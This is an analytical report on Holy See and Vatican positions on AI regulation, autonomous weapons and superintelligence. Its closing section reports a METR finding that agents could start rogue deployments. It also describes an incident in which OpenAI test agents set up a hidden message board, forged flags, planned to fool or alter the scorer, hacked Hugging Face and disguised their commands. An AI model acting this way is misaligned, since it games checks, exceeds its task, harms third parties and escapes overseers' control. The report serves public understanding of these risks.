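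The decree's most specific rules concern who makes decisions. Officials may use AI to speed up administrative procedures, but a person remains solely responsible for the resulting decisions (Article 10). Courts may use it only to organise their work and research the law, and only the judge may interpret the law, weigh evidence and issue rulings (Article 12). The Vatican's small legal system therefore already allows AI but forbids delegating certain decisions to it.

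Oversight is weaker. A commission of five officials from the legal, telecommunications and security offices monitors how the administration uses AI and reports every six months. According to Vatican City State's *The Principles behind the Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, the president of the administration appoints the members and can replace them after three years, which makes it hard to call the commission independent. The decree also leaves the use of AI in security to a later regulation, although that is where the risk to people's freedom may be greatest.

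The Holy See itself has moved more slowly. In May 2026 it set up an AI commission spanning several of its departments, which first met on 17 June, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican AI commission holds 1st meeting*. In December, Cardinal Czerny said "we are just getting started" and promised guidelines for the Holy See and for dioceses, according to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026).

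### What Leo XIV adds in *Magnifica Humanitas*

In §§97–110 of his encyclical, Leo XIV treats AI as a valuable tool that is never neutral, because technology "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate, and use it". A hiring program trained on a company's past choices can repeat the company's prejudices even if nobody running the program is prejudiced. Leo therefore wants people to be responsible at every stage, from designing and funding a system to using it.

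He also asks for legal frameworks and independent oversight. ITIF's *The Vatican's “AI Monopolies” Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026) quotes his call for regulatory tools capable of "curbing the distorting effects of technological power" and his view that governments can no longer rely solely on the market's "invisible hand". Oversight should be independent because a company that audits itself decides which problems to look for. An outside inspector would need access to the system and the power to make the company change it.

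Leo is also willing to slow AI development where necessary. This goes beyond Francis's request for a treaty, which might regulate AI without delaying it. A health service that followed Leo could introduce a diagnostic program in a few hospitals and wait for the results before extending it. Slowing development is much milder than the moratorium his diplomats want on autonomous weapons, but voluntary principles could hardly achieve it, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

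AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Leo objects that a few people may decide which values those are. If a company trains a model to follow the company's moral rules perfectly, the model is aligned with the company, even though hundreds of millions of users had no say in the rules. Better alignment techniques would make this problem worse, because they would give more influence to whoever wrote the rules.

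Somebody has to choose the values, and a government might choose worse ones than a company. Public rules would at least let people see the choice and, in countries that allow dissent, contest it. Leo's objection therefore supports wide participation and outside scrutiny, but it offers little guidance on what a well-behaved system should do when its users disagree.

He returned to the question of institutions on 30 October 2026, in an address to AI researchers at the Vatican. He told them that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that would put ethical principles into practice, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). The organisation for AI that his diplomats proposed again three weeks later could be one such institution. He also called for a ban on autonomous weapons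 in the same address, as Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* reported, so he evidently saw no conflict between banning these weapons and regulating other AI.

Between 2020 and 2026, the Holy See first asked companies for promises, then asked governments for laws, and finally asked for laws that could restrain companies. None of these texts binds any government outside the Vatican.

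### What it means to disarm AI

At the encyclical's launch, Leo said that AI "now demands to be disarmed" and freed from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", as Fortune (2026) reported. In the encyclical, he describes the "armed" competition as economic and cognitive as well as military, with companies racing for customers and data and governments for prestige and control. Disarming AI would end its role in these races but leave the technology in use.

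This is looser than the usual idea of disarmament. Under a nuclear treaty, inspectors can count warheads, and each side can see that the other is giving up as much as it is. Leo's comparison does not include a way to measure whether AI has become less "armed". Governments could measure military contracts, how much computing power a few companies own, or how quickly developers release new models, and each measure would lead to a different policy.

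Leo also calls for freeing technology from "monopolistic control", which partly conflicts with his complaint about a race. Breaking up a dominant company would create more competitors, who might race harder. A single cautious company could slow down without being overtaken, but it would hold the kind of power he fears. Public rules that bind every competitor could reduce both dangers, which may be why he relies on law and oversight more than on competition.

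### Three ways to separate weapons from other AI

The Holy See has not set out a single test that explains why autonomous weapons should be banned and other AI should not. Its documents suggest three possible criteria: what the system is for, what kind of decision people delegate to it, and whether the harm is reversible.

| System | Made to kill? | Makes a decision that belongs to a person? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Holy See's position |
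|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous drone that hunts people | Yes | Yes | No | Prohibit it |
| Armed drone with a remote pilot | Yes | No | No | Criticises the detachment; seeks no ban on the weapon |
| Software that decides a patient's treatment | No | Yes | Sometimes | People must decide; the software may assist |
| Software that rules on a court case | No | Yes | Often, on appeal | Vatican City reserves rulings to judges |
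| Software that refuses loans | No | Yes | Usually | Condemns the delegation; seeks no ban on the software |

The most obvious difference is purpose, since people build weapons to destroy and credit software to estimate whether a borrower will repay. In *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican asks for a clear stand against all applications that "inherently threaten human life and dignity" (§103), which is consistent with a distinction based on purpose. Purpose helps explain why the Holy See would not ban most AI, but not why it would ban only some weapons. It has not proposed a treaty against rifles, which have the same purpose as autonomous drones, and it would let states keep some autonomous weapons, probably including a warship's anti-missile guns.

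An explanation based on the kind of decision being delegated fits the documents better. In §198 Leo forbids people to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to machines, and his diplomats are asking states to apply that rule to war. But the Holy See also objects to delegating decisions in hospitals and courts, where it doesn't want to ban the technology.

Most of this difficulty disappears because delegation is optional in medical software but defines an autonomous weapon. A hospital can take the final decision away from its software and still have a useful diagnostic tool, since a doctor can read the result and decide. If an army takes the choice of target away from an autonomous drone, the drone becomes remotely piloted, and the Holy See would not ban it. The same rule against delegation therefore forbids one way of using medical software but forbids autonomous weapons entirely.

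The risk of irreversible harm is not enough to decide which machines to ban. A surgeon who amputates the wrong leg on a program's advice has caused permanent harm, and so may an office that sends an asylum seeker back to a country where he is killed. A driverless car can also kill someone, but that is a reason to make such cars safe, and few people would call each turn of the wheel a moral decision. If governments banned every machine that could do permanent damage, they would ban a great deal of ordinary technology.

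But irreversibility does affect when a person has to be involved. A right of appeal might be enough for some civilian decisions. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, for example, a human reviewer can overturn the decision the following week. An appeal could never be enough for weapons, because it can't bring back someone a drone has killed, so any human judgement must come before the strike.

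The different treatment also has practical reasons. A general ban would sacrifice the benefits of AI, which Leo writes can "heal, connect, educate and protect". Courts and inspectors can usually investigate a bank in peacetime, but no regulator accompanies a drone crew in a war. Diplomats also had a treaty designed for restricting particular weapons, but nothing comparable for the rest of AI.

### Credit, jobs and public services

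In §§102–104 Leo discusses decisions about credit, jobs and public services. The Verge Today's *Pope ai encyclical tech industry reactions* (2026) quotes him as saying that the use of AI in such matters "touches on rights, opportunities, status and freedom". He condemns leaving these decisions to machines but does not ask governments to ban the software, so he does not treat delegation alone as enough to justify banning a technology.

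Leo's principle rules out, for example, a bank letting software approve or refuse loan applications with no human review. It favours having the software score applicants and a loan officer make the decision. It is less clear about a system in which the software decides but a person reviews disputed refusals and can reverse them. Under that system, people who don't know how to appeal would never get a human decision.

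European law shows how a government can restrict the delegation of decisions to machines without banning the technology. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Lenders may still use scores, but they cannot avoid the rule by having an employee relay the score.

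Described this way, banning weapons and regulating other AI are less different. A rule that no machine may make the final decision to refuse someone a loan is also a prohibition, though it prohibits an act rather than a technology. The Holy See goes further with weapons, where it wants to stop development as well as use. The gravity of killing and the lack of supervision in war are good reasons for this difference.

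Civilian systems can nevertheless cause severe harm. For years the Dutch tax authority used risk-scoring software to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded the money back. Some families lost their homes, and the authorities took more than a thousand children from affected families into care. Officials took part in these decisions, so the case also shows that adding a person does not ensure that anyone exercises judgement, as with the operator who approves 60 targets an hour.

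Human decisions are not always kinder, either. Bank managers once turned away women and members of minorities, and a well-tested score can be fairer to them. Francis answered in his 2023 message that algorithms must not set aside "compassion, mercy and forgiveness" or deny people the chance to leave their past behind. A loan officer can believe that a former gambler has changed. But many small decisions, such as whether to extend an overdraft by fifty euros, do not seem to need a moral judgement. Governments that follow Leo would have to determine which decisions do.

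### Too vague and too close to industry

Some critics who agree with Leo's diagnosis want more precise remedies. In Social Europe's *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu asks for antitrust action against dominant platforms, public investment in AI that complements workers, and rights over personal data. He thinks Leo should have challenged the industry's aim of building machines that imitate and replace people. An AI that a nurse can consult about unusual symptoms lets the nurse do more, while one that copies the nurse's existing work mainly saves the hospital a salary.

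Acemoglu also asks for regulation of autonomous weapons, but the Holy See has made detailed proposals on those. His complaint is fairer for civilian AI. In the encyclical, Leo calls for independent oversight but doesn't specify which systems it should cover or what an inspector could order a company to do. Leo could reply that an encyclical is meant to last longer than any particular regulation. In October he told researchers that people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" applications of AI, citing §§97 and 104. That wording leaves open the hardest question, which is when rejection is necessary. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus 2026), an enthusiastic account by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quotes the remark.

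The Holy See's ties to the industry raise another doubt, because companies can gain respectability from them without changing their products. Microsoft and IBM helped launch the Rome Call, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, appeared beside Leo when he presented the encyclical. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* noted that the pope criticised AI companies while hosting one. It also quoted Taylor Black, a Microsoft executive who also directs an AI institute at the Catholic University of America.

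These ties do not appear to have softened the Holy See's demands, which became stricter over the same six years. A pope who wants developers to change also has some reason to talk to them. The Rome Call deserves more suspicion than the encyclical, because its corporate signatories could largely interpret its principles for themselves.

Hurley (2026), in *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, says it is fair to ask whether the Church is well placed to advise on regulation, but concludes that Leo understands those failures. The Church's history supports his demand for outside oversight, since bishops who investigated abuse by their own priests often protected the institution. That history also makes the Vatican City AI commission's lack of independence harder to excuse.

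### Hostile to innovation

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with technology companies among its donors, made the opposite criticism. ITIF's *AI Is Not Another Tower of Babel* (2026) rejects the claim that AI is not neutral by comparing it to a hammer, which can build a home or serve as a weapon. The comparison works poorly for a credit model, which, unlike a hammer, contains a record of whom lenders refused in the past. ITIF also objects that technologies have no moral agency. Leo agrees, which is why he holds people responsible for them.

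Its point about benefits is better. Rules that prevent harm do not by themselves bring a diagnostic tool to a village without a doctor. If a slower introduction prevents ten wrong diagnoses but leaves a hundred patients undiagnosed, the delay does more harm than good. Applying Leo's request to slow down "where necessary" requires a way to compare those losses. Defenders reply that he does not oppose technology as such. Paolo Carozza, a law professor who co-chairs Meta's Oversight Board, called the encyclical "not an anti-technology document" in National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’*.

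The critics also accuse Leo of neglecting subsidiarity. Magatte, in *The Pope Is Right About AI*, accepts that companies should be liable for harm but complains that Leo defends the principle and then turns to regulation from above. In its article on monopolies, ITIF argues that the Church has traditionally used subsidiarity to limit the state, and doubts that international bodies would do better than markets and national laws. But the principle also allows a higher authority to act when lower ones cannot. A town council cannot inspect a model that a foreign company trained abroad, and a small country may not be able to either.

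ITIF adds that Leo XIII wrote *Rerum Novarum* in 1891, after more than a century of industrial development, whereas Leo XIV is judging AI much earlier in its development. Early rules may well address the wrong problems, but several generations of factory workers lived through that century, and many would have welcomed an earlier encyclical.

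## What popes, Vatican bodies and their advisers have said about superintelligence

As of 5 December 2026, the Holy See does not appear to have called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Some people close to it have, and so has a group that met in Rome at a Church event. Their position is easy to confuse with the Holy See's because the same few people appear repeatedly, sometimes inside Vatican buildings.

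The Vatican's doctrinal office discussed superintelligence by name in January 2025, and almost two years later the Holy See has not demanded a ban. By contrast, within two years of first raising the subject of autonomous weapons, it had asked states to prohibit them.

### General AI in *Antiqua et nova*

*Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's doctrinal note on AI, distinguishes in §9 between "narrow AI", which does one kind of task such as translating or predicting the path of a storm, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that could perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. It says that some people argue AGI could one day become "superintelligence" and surpass human intellectual capacities, while others fear that such developments could "eclipse the human person". It does not choose between these views. In §104 it calls AGI "hypothetical", a description that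 fits less well now than it did when the note was published.

Its own objection is to the word "intelligence". Human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, emotions and relationships with others, while engineers judge machine intelligence by results. The Vatican concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but does not have "the ability to think" (§12). On this view, a superintelligent machine would outperform people without being more intelligent in the full sense. This would not make it any safer, because machines don't need to think in the Vatican's sense to be highly capable, as chess programs that beat every grandmaster already show.

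Archbishop Balestrero had said in his speech that no algorithm could replicate moral judgement. Five months later, the Vatican wrote in the note that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" (§32). The word "currently" makes the note slightly less categorical about the future, since it leaves open whether a later system could, although the Vatican also wrote that AI cannot possess many of the capabilities specific to human life (§105).

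The warning about AGI in §§104–105 is religious. The Vatican says that as people lose their connection with God, some may look to AI for meaning, and that putting something people have made in God's place is idolatry. It thinks AI could be more seductive than the idols in the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak. It adds that people would really be worshipping humanity, which would become "enslaved to its own work".

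Governments cannot do much with this warning because idolatry depends on how people regard a machine. A lonely person can make an idol of a fairly simple chatbot, and a laboratory could build a superintelligent system that everyone treated as equipment. The Vatican's remark in §104 that people are "increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines is closer to what worries AI researchers, but the Vatican draws no rule from it.

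### Existential risk as a danger of weapons

The Vatican discusses the survival of humanity in a different part of the note, on warfare. In §101, it argues that a "small step" separates machines that kill precisely by themselves from machines capable of large-scale destruction. For this reason, some AI researchers fear an "existential risk", meaning that the technology could threaten whole regions or even humanity. The Vatican says this danger "demands serious attention" and connects it with the Second Vatican Council's call, in the 1960s, to think about war in an entirely new way.

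Many researchers also use the term "existential risk" for the danger that a very capable system might pursue aims its developers did not intend and prevent anyone from stopping it. Such a system could begin as a research assistant or a manager of computer networks, without any military involvement. The argument in §101 starts from machines that already kill, so it does not cover this case. A government could address the concern in §101 by keeping AI out of its weapons while a company in the same country went on building superintelligence.

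In §102 the Vatican then grants that these "theoretical risks of AI deserve attention", but finds it more urgent that people with bad intentions might misuse the technology. It describes AI, like other tools, as an extension of human power. That description fits a forged video or a guided missile much better than a system that nobody can control, because the problem with such a system would be that it no longer behaved like a tool.

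In §103, the Vatican wants a clear stand against applications that "inherently threaten human life and dignity". A reader could stretch this phrase to cover superintelligence, but the next sentence calls for careful discernment "particularly in military defense applications", so the passage is probably still about war.

### Transhumanism and posthumanism

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV devotes §§111–130, directly after his call to disarm AI, to transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people past their present limits, for example with implants that improve memory or treatments that postpone death for centuries. Some posthumanists expect machines to succeed us, while others, mostly in universities, reject the idea that humans have a special place in the world.

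These movements overlap with the pursuit of superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the best-known book on superintelligence in 2014, had earlier co-founded an international transhumanist association. *Antiqua et nova* mentions superintelligence and "super-longevity" in the same sentence. At a Vatican meeting in October 2026, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark quoted heads of AI companies as predicting that people will be "the first species ever to design our own descendants" (Catholic Culture, *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*).

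A pope can reject transhumanism without taking any position on superintelligence. The Catholic objection to transhumanism is about what people do to themselves, and a company can train a superintelligent system without altering anyone's body or brain. Francis made a similar argument in his 2024 World Day of Peace message, warning that by trying to overcome every limit "we risk losing control over ourselves". His warning was about human ambition and would apply even if the machines worked perfectly.

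The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrinal office, took the same approach. Its *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, which the Vatican (2026) published in March, discusses transhumanism and posthumanism under the heading of life as a gift, with sections on building an identity from "the body given" and on being a gift to others.

Two things suggest that Leo did not mean §§111–130 as a demand to ban superintelligence. Acemoglu complained that Leo should have challenged the industry's aim of replacing people, which would be an odd complaint if Leo had asked governments in the encyclical to ban the most extreme version of that aim. And when Leo presented five main points to AI researchers in October, he cited passages from the encyclical for each one, but never from these twenty paragraphs.

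### Leo XIV's warnings in autumn 2026

In September 2026 several leaders of the AI industry called for slower development. *Experts* (Christian, 2026) reports that two Catholic experts on AI thought those calls were worth heeding. The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI* reported on 18 September that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State, had said "the future of humanity" was at stake and had called for international cooperation.

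Ten days later, on the flight home from France, Leo told journalists that he was not "in panic mode" about an AI catastrophe, but that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe*). He said he could still "sleep at night" but cautioned against dismissing warnings about the risks to humanity (OSV News, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real*). Remarks on an aeroplane carry little authority as Church teaching, but these suggest that Leo takes the possibility of a catastrophe more seriously than *Antiqua et nova* did when it called such risks theoretical.

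Leo XIV came closest to discussing superintelligence in an address on 30 October, whose official Italian text is titled *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026). He said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than one that is "exceptionally powerful but whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or ...", in the English version Marcus reproduces. According to Silverman, he posted the same sentence on X that day.

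Many people who want to stop superintelligence would make their case in almost those words, but Leo ranked one kind of system above another without forbidding the worse one. A company trying to build superintelligence could agree with him completely and promise that its own system will be reliable.

He also spoke of a responsibility to "reject" AI when necessary, but he was referring to its "applications". A single superintelligent system might both design medicines and run a bank's investments. If governments rejected bad applications one at a time, a developer could still build the system and offer it for the permitted ones. In the five points of the address, Leo asked states to ban only lethal autonomous weapons.

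In the same address, Leo warns against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, which he thinks would obscure who is responsible and leave injured people "to confront a faceless entity". If a very capable AI system ran a company and the law treated it as a person, a worker it had cheated might have no human to sue. This would be a problem however intelligent the system became, but a government could address it by denying AI systems legal personhood, without banning superintelligence.

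The omission of superintelligence is more noticeable given his audience. The Pontifical Academy for Life had organised the day's discussions with the Future of Life Institute, led by Tegmark, which campaigns to ban both autonomous weapons and superintelligence. Members of the Vatican's new AI commission took part. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the meeting that leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and concede that success could well kill everyone. Catholic Culture reports that he said developers must turn aside before it is too late.

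Russell and Tegmark spoke at a private session before the group met the pope, and Tegmark recommended what a commission might propose, according to Marcus, who also spoke. Leo thanked the participants for their concerns and proposals, but his own objection to treating AI as a race was that people who look only at the finish line forget "those who are left behind", which is a worry about injustice more than extinction. Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, the Academy's president, said that scientists and the Church approach AI from different points of view and asked how they could "guide its development", whereas Russell wanted to abandon the developers' current path.

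### The human fraternity appeal of September 2025

The earliest text from a Church event to ask for a halt was *Fraternity in the Age of AI*, an appeal from the World Meeting on Human Fraternity in Rome in September 2025. St Peter's Basilica and the Fratelli Tutti Foundation, which promotes Francis's encyclical of that name, organised the meeting. A working group on AI, coordinated by the Franciscan friar Paolo Benanti, produced the appeal. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who made modern AI possible, as well as Russell and Tegmark.

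The signatories wanted AI to remain a tool under human control. They held that building systems nobody can control is morally unacceptable and should be illegal. They concluded that nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public has clearly consented. In the same list of principles, they said that AI must never make life-and-death decisions, and named war, policing, border control, medicine and the courts.

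So a document written at a Church event already contained both the demand to keep machines from deciding to kill and the demand to halt superintelligence. The participants spoke for themselves, though, and a Vatican institution does not adopt every text its guests sign. The Holy See has continued to press the first demand in Geneva but has not taken up the one on superintelligence.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

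Five weeks later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". These conditions are almost the same as those in the September appeal.

The Statement uses the word "prohibition", but it asks for what diplomats would call a moratorium, because it says when the halt could end. The Holy See's proposed moratorium on autonomous weapons would end when states conclude a treaty, and everyone can see whether that has happened. Someone would have to judge whether the Statement's conditions had been met. It does not explain who would decide that scientists agree, how much dissent a consensus can contain, or whether "public buy-in" means a referendum, a vote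 in parliament or a good opinion poll. It also does not define the body that would enforce the halt. A treaty would have to settle these questions, which a short public statement can leave open.

The Statement concerns only superintelligence and says that other AI tools may bring great improvements in health and prosperity. A person can therefore sign it and still agree with Leo that AI can heal and educate.

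Benanti, who teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome and advised Francis on AI, signed the petition. Newspapers often call him the pope's AI adviser, which makes his signature look more official than it is. A papal adviser who signs a petition does not commit the Holy See. Steve Bannon, formerly President Trump's chief strategist, also signed. He is Catholic too, but he had attacked Francis for years, and his signature is not evidence of the Vatican's views.

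Benanti's signature still shows that a priest who had worked on AI with the Vatican for years saw nothing in Catholic teaching that prevented him from supporting the halt. He could also make the case for it to others at the Vatican. Tegmark has appealed to the Church openly, telling a forum at the headquarters of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that it must advocate pausing both AGI and superintelligence until someone works out how to control them, according to Justin McLellan in The Irish Catholic. His appeal implies that the Church was not already doing so.

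### The Rome Declaration of July 2026

From 14 to 16 July 2026, Nobel laureates met scientists, religious leaders and former politicians to discuss AI and nuclear war. According to CADE Project's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI*, the Vatican hosted the first two days at Borgo Laudato si’, part of the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, and the last session took place in Rome's city hall. The organisers described the meeting as growing out of *Magnifica Humanitas* (Religion Watch, 2026, *On/File*).

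The participants ended by signing a declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the pope's vicar for Rome, was present, according to Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI*. Rome Reports' *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* says that Andrea Ciucci, the chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, called the text particularly important because Nobel laureates had signed it. But the heading attributes the declaration to the participants, and Ciucci's praise does not make it a position of the Holy See.

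The declaration does not use the word "superintelligence". Its main request about advanced AI is that governments, companies and international organisations "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" by setting up shared mechanisms such as verification and outside evaluations. Frontier AI means the most capable systems at any given time. The word "enable" makes the request more modest than some reports suggest. The declaration asks for the means to slow down together, because a company that cannot check on its rivals will not want to be the only one to stop.

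A stricter passage concerns "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which each AI system designs a better successor and no people take part in the research. Many researchers consider this the fastest route to superintelligence. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly says that no organisation should start such a process, and no government should permit it, without the means to monitor the systems and halt them if necessary.

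This condition is easier to meet than those in the Statement. A company with good monitoring and a reliable way to shut down its computers could claim to satisfy it, whatever most scientists or voters thought. The signatories gave governments a part in the decision, so a company could not approve itself. But they did not say what evidence a government should demand that the shutdown would work on a system cleverer than its operators, and people who fear superintelligence are least likely to be satisfied on that point.

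The signatories were more definite about nuclear weapons. They wanted a treaty to prohibit the reckless use of AI in nuclear command systems, and said that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch. The CADE Project lists autonomous weapons among the declaration's subjects, but the text has no provision on weapons that choose their own targets, apart from this rule on nuclear launches.

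The table sets out how far each text goes.

| Text | Who speaks | Does it name superintelligence? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Antiqua et nova*, January 2025 | Two Vatican departments, with the pope's approval | Yes, as something some people expect | Attention to the risks, with misuse first; a ban on autonomous weapons |
| Human fraternity appeal, September 2025 | Participants in a Church event | Yes | No development until scientists agree it is safe and the public consents |
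| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Individual signatories | Yes | A prohibition with nearly the same conditions |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Participants in an assembly the Vatican partly hosted | No | The means for a coordinated slowdown; no automated self-improvement that people cannot monitor and halt |
| Leo XIV's address, October 2026 | The pope | Not in its five points | Rejection of some applications; steps toward banning autonomous weapons |

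### Catholic thinkers with reasons to doubt a ban

The American Catholic philosopher Edward Feser argues in *Immortal Souls* (2024) that the intellect is immaterial, so no computer will ever have one. *Antiqua et nova* comes fairly close to this view when it denies that AI can think. Someone who agrees with Feser may find the debate about superintelligence confused, but the *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence by what a system can do. A machine that could outwit every general and banker would fall under the proposed prohibition whether or not it had an intellect, and Feser's argument gives no reason to think such a machine can't be built.

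Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian at Villanova University, is hopeful about AI for religious reasons. In *Re-Enchanting the Earth* (2020) she draws on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who thought that evolution was carrying humanity toward a deeper unity in God. Delio sees AI as a possible part of that development. If she is right, a long halt could delay something good. But Teilhard thought this unity would come about through love, and it is hard to see how a machine that escaped human control would help bring it about.

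Both books came out before the Statement, so neither is a reply to it. A Catholic official who wanted to oppose a ban on superintelligence today would find better support in §102 of *Antiqua et nova*, which directs attention to the harm people can already do with AI. Diplomats working on a treaty against superintelligence would have less time to work on drones that are killing people now. But the Holy See has pursued two disarmament causes at once before. In November 2026, some of its diplomats were working on autonomous weapons in Geneva while others prepared for the nuclear conference that opened ten days later.

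## Whether the case against autonomous weapons carries over to superintelligence

Leo XIV's rule in §198 of *Magnifica Humanitas* covers any "lethal or otherwise irreversible" decision, so an argument for banning superintelligence can start from the same sentence that his diplomats apply to drones. But the argument also needs several premises that Leo does not supply.

### From the encyclical to a ban on superintelligence

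The extended argument goes roughly like this:

1. People may not entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems.
2. A superintelligence would make such decisions, or steer the people who make them.
3. Nobody could keep effective control over it while it did so.
4. To build a superintelligence is therefore to entrust it with those decisions.
5. So nobody may build one.

Only the first step comes from the encyclical. The third step takes the word "effective" from Leo, but he uses it as a standard for people who use force and does not predict that control of a superintelligence would fail. The International Theological Commission, an advisory body, came closer to predicting this in March 2026. Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster* quotes the commission's warning that artificial general intelligence "could have profound consequences that risk escaping human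 control" where people weaken or abandon parts of their own intelligence.

In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Haggstrom criticises Leo for leaving out the risk to humanity from a superintelligent AI with the wrong aims. The evidence for the second and third steps therefore has to come from people who study AI.

The second step is a forecast about how owners will use a superintelligence as much as about the machine itself. A superintelligence that only designed batteries would make few irreversible decisions. But developers want systems that can do nearly everything, and their customers would presumably use them in power grids, drug trials and armies. The forecast is plausible, although a law could change how customers use these systems.

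### Building a system and entrusting decisions to it

The fourth step of the argument is the weakest. A drone that hunts people is built to make the forbidden decision, which is a good reason to stop its development as well as its use. A superintelligence has no such single purpose. A laboratory could train one and keep it on an isolated computer, as two laboratories still keep samples of smallpox, without entrusting any decisions to it.

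A supporter of the ban can answer that a superintelligence would take decisions nobody had given it. Perhaps it would, but then its developers would have been reckless. They would not have "entrusted" it with those decisions, just as a zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked has not entrusted the tiger with deciding who lives. How reckless the developers were would depend on how likely the superintelligence was to take such decisions.

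If a superintelligence would make only the decisions people handed over to it, states could forbid people to hand decisions over and still allow it to be built. If it would seize decisions, building it is wrong because it is dangerous, and the argument against building it is only as strong as the evidence of that danger. Either way, §198 does not by itself forbid building one.

In an intermediate case, people hand over decisions because their competitors do. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, accuses the leading companies of already "cutting humans out of the process of AI development". Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such a treaty. Developers who can foresee that their customers will delegate irreversible decisions resemble a barman who keeps serving someone he knows will drive home. Catholic moral theology calls this cooperation in another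 person's wrongdoing and judges it partly by how closely the help contributes to the wrong. This is probably the best defence of the fourth step, though it still leaves governments the option of making the delegation illegal.

### A superintelligence that only gives advice

In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, replies to Miotti that he sees no reason to think a superintelligent system would do anything except "sit there waiting for some input from us". If a government built such a system, connected it to nothing, and let officials ask it questions, the officials would make every decision, so formally they would have delegated nothing.

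Whether people stayed in control of a superintelligence would depend on whether they could check its answers. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line even if none of them could have found it, and engineers can test a bridge design before anyone drives across. But nobody can test in advance which of three responses to a naval blockade will avoid a war. The system's reasons might fill a thousand pages. After it had been right fifty times, a minister who overruled it would have to explain why, and most ministers would not overrule it. An operator who approves 60 targets an hour has the same difficulty, and better software makes the problem worse because people check its output less.

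The argument therefore does not apply to an AI adviser when people can verify its answers, but it does apply to many of the questions that matter most in war, where they cannot. This supports rules about what officials may rely on. It supports a ban on building the adviser only if one also expects someone to connect it to the internet later. That is reasonable to expect, because a system that can act is worth more to its owner than one that can only give advice.

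### Evidence that people can lose control

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

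In July, agents at OpenAI did something on a much larger scale while the company was running a security test called ExploitGym. In this test, each agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks, and while looking for a way to cheat, they found traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. On 8 July, one agent turned the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

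Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they began looking for ways to fool the scorer or alter the records. OpenAI had not set up that check. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain commands that agents had disguised as other commands.

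OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

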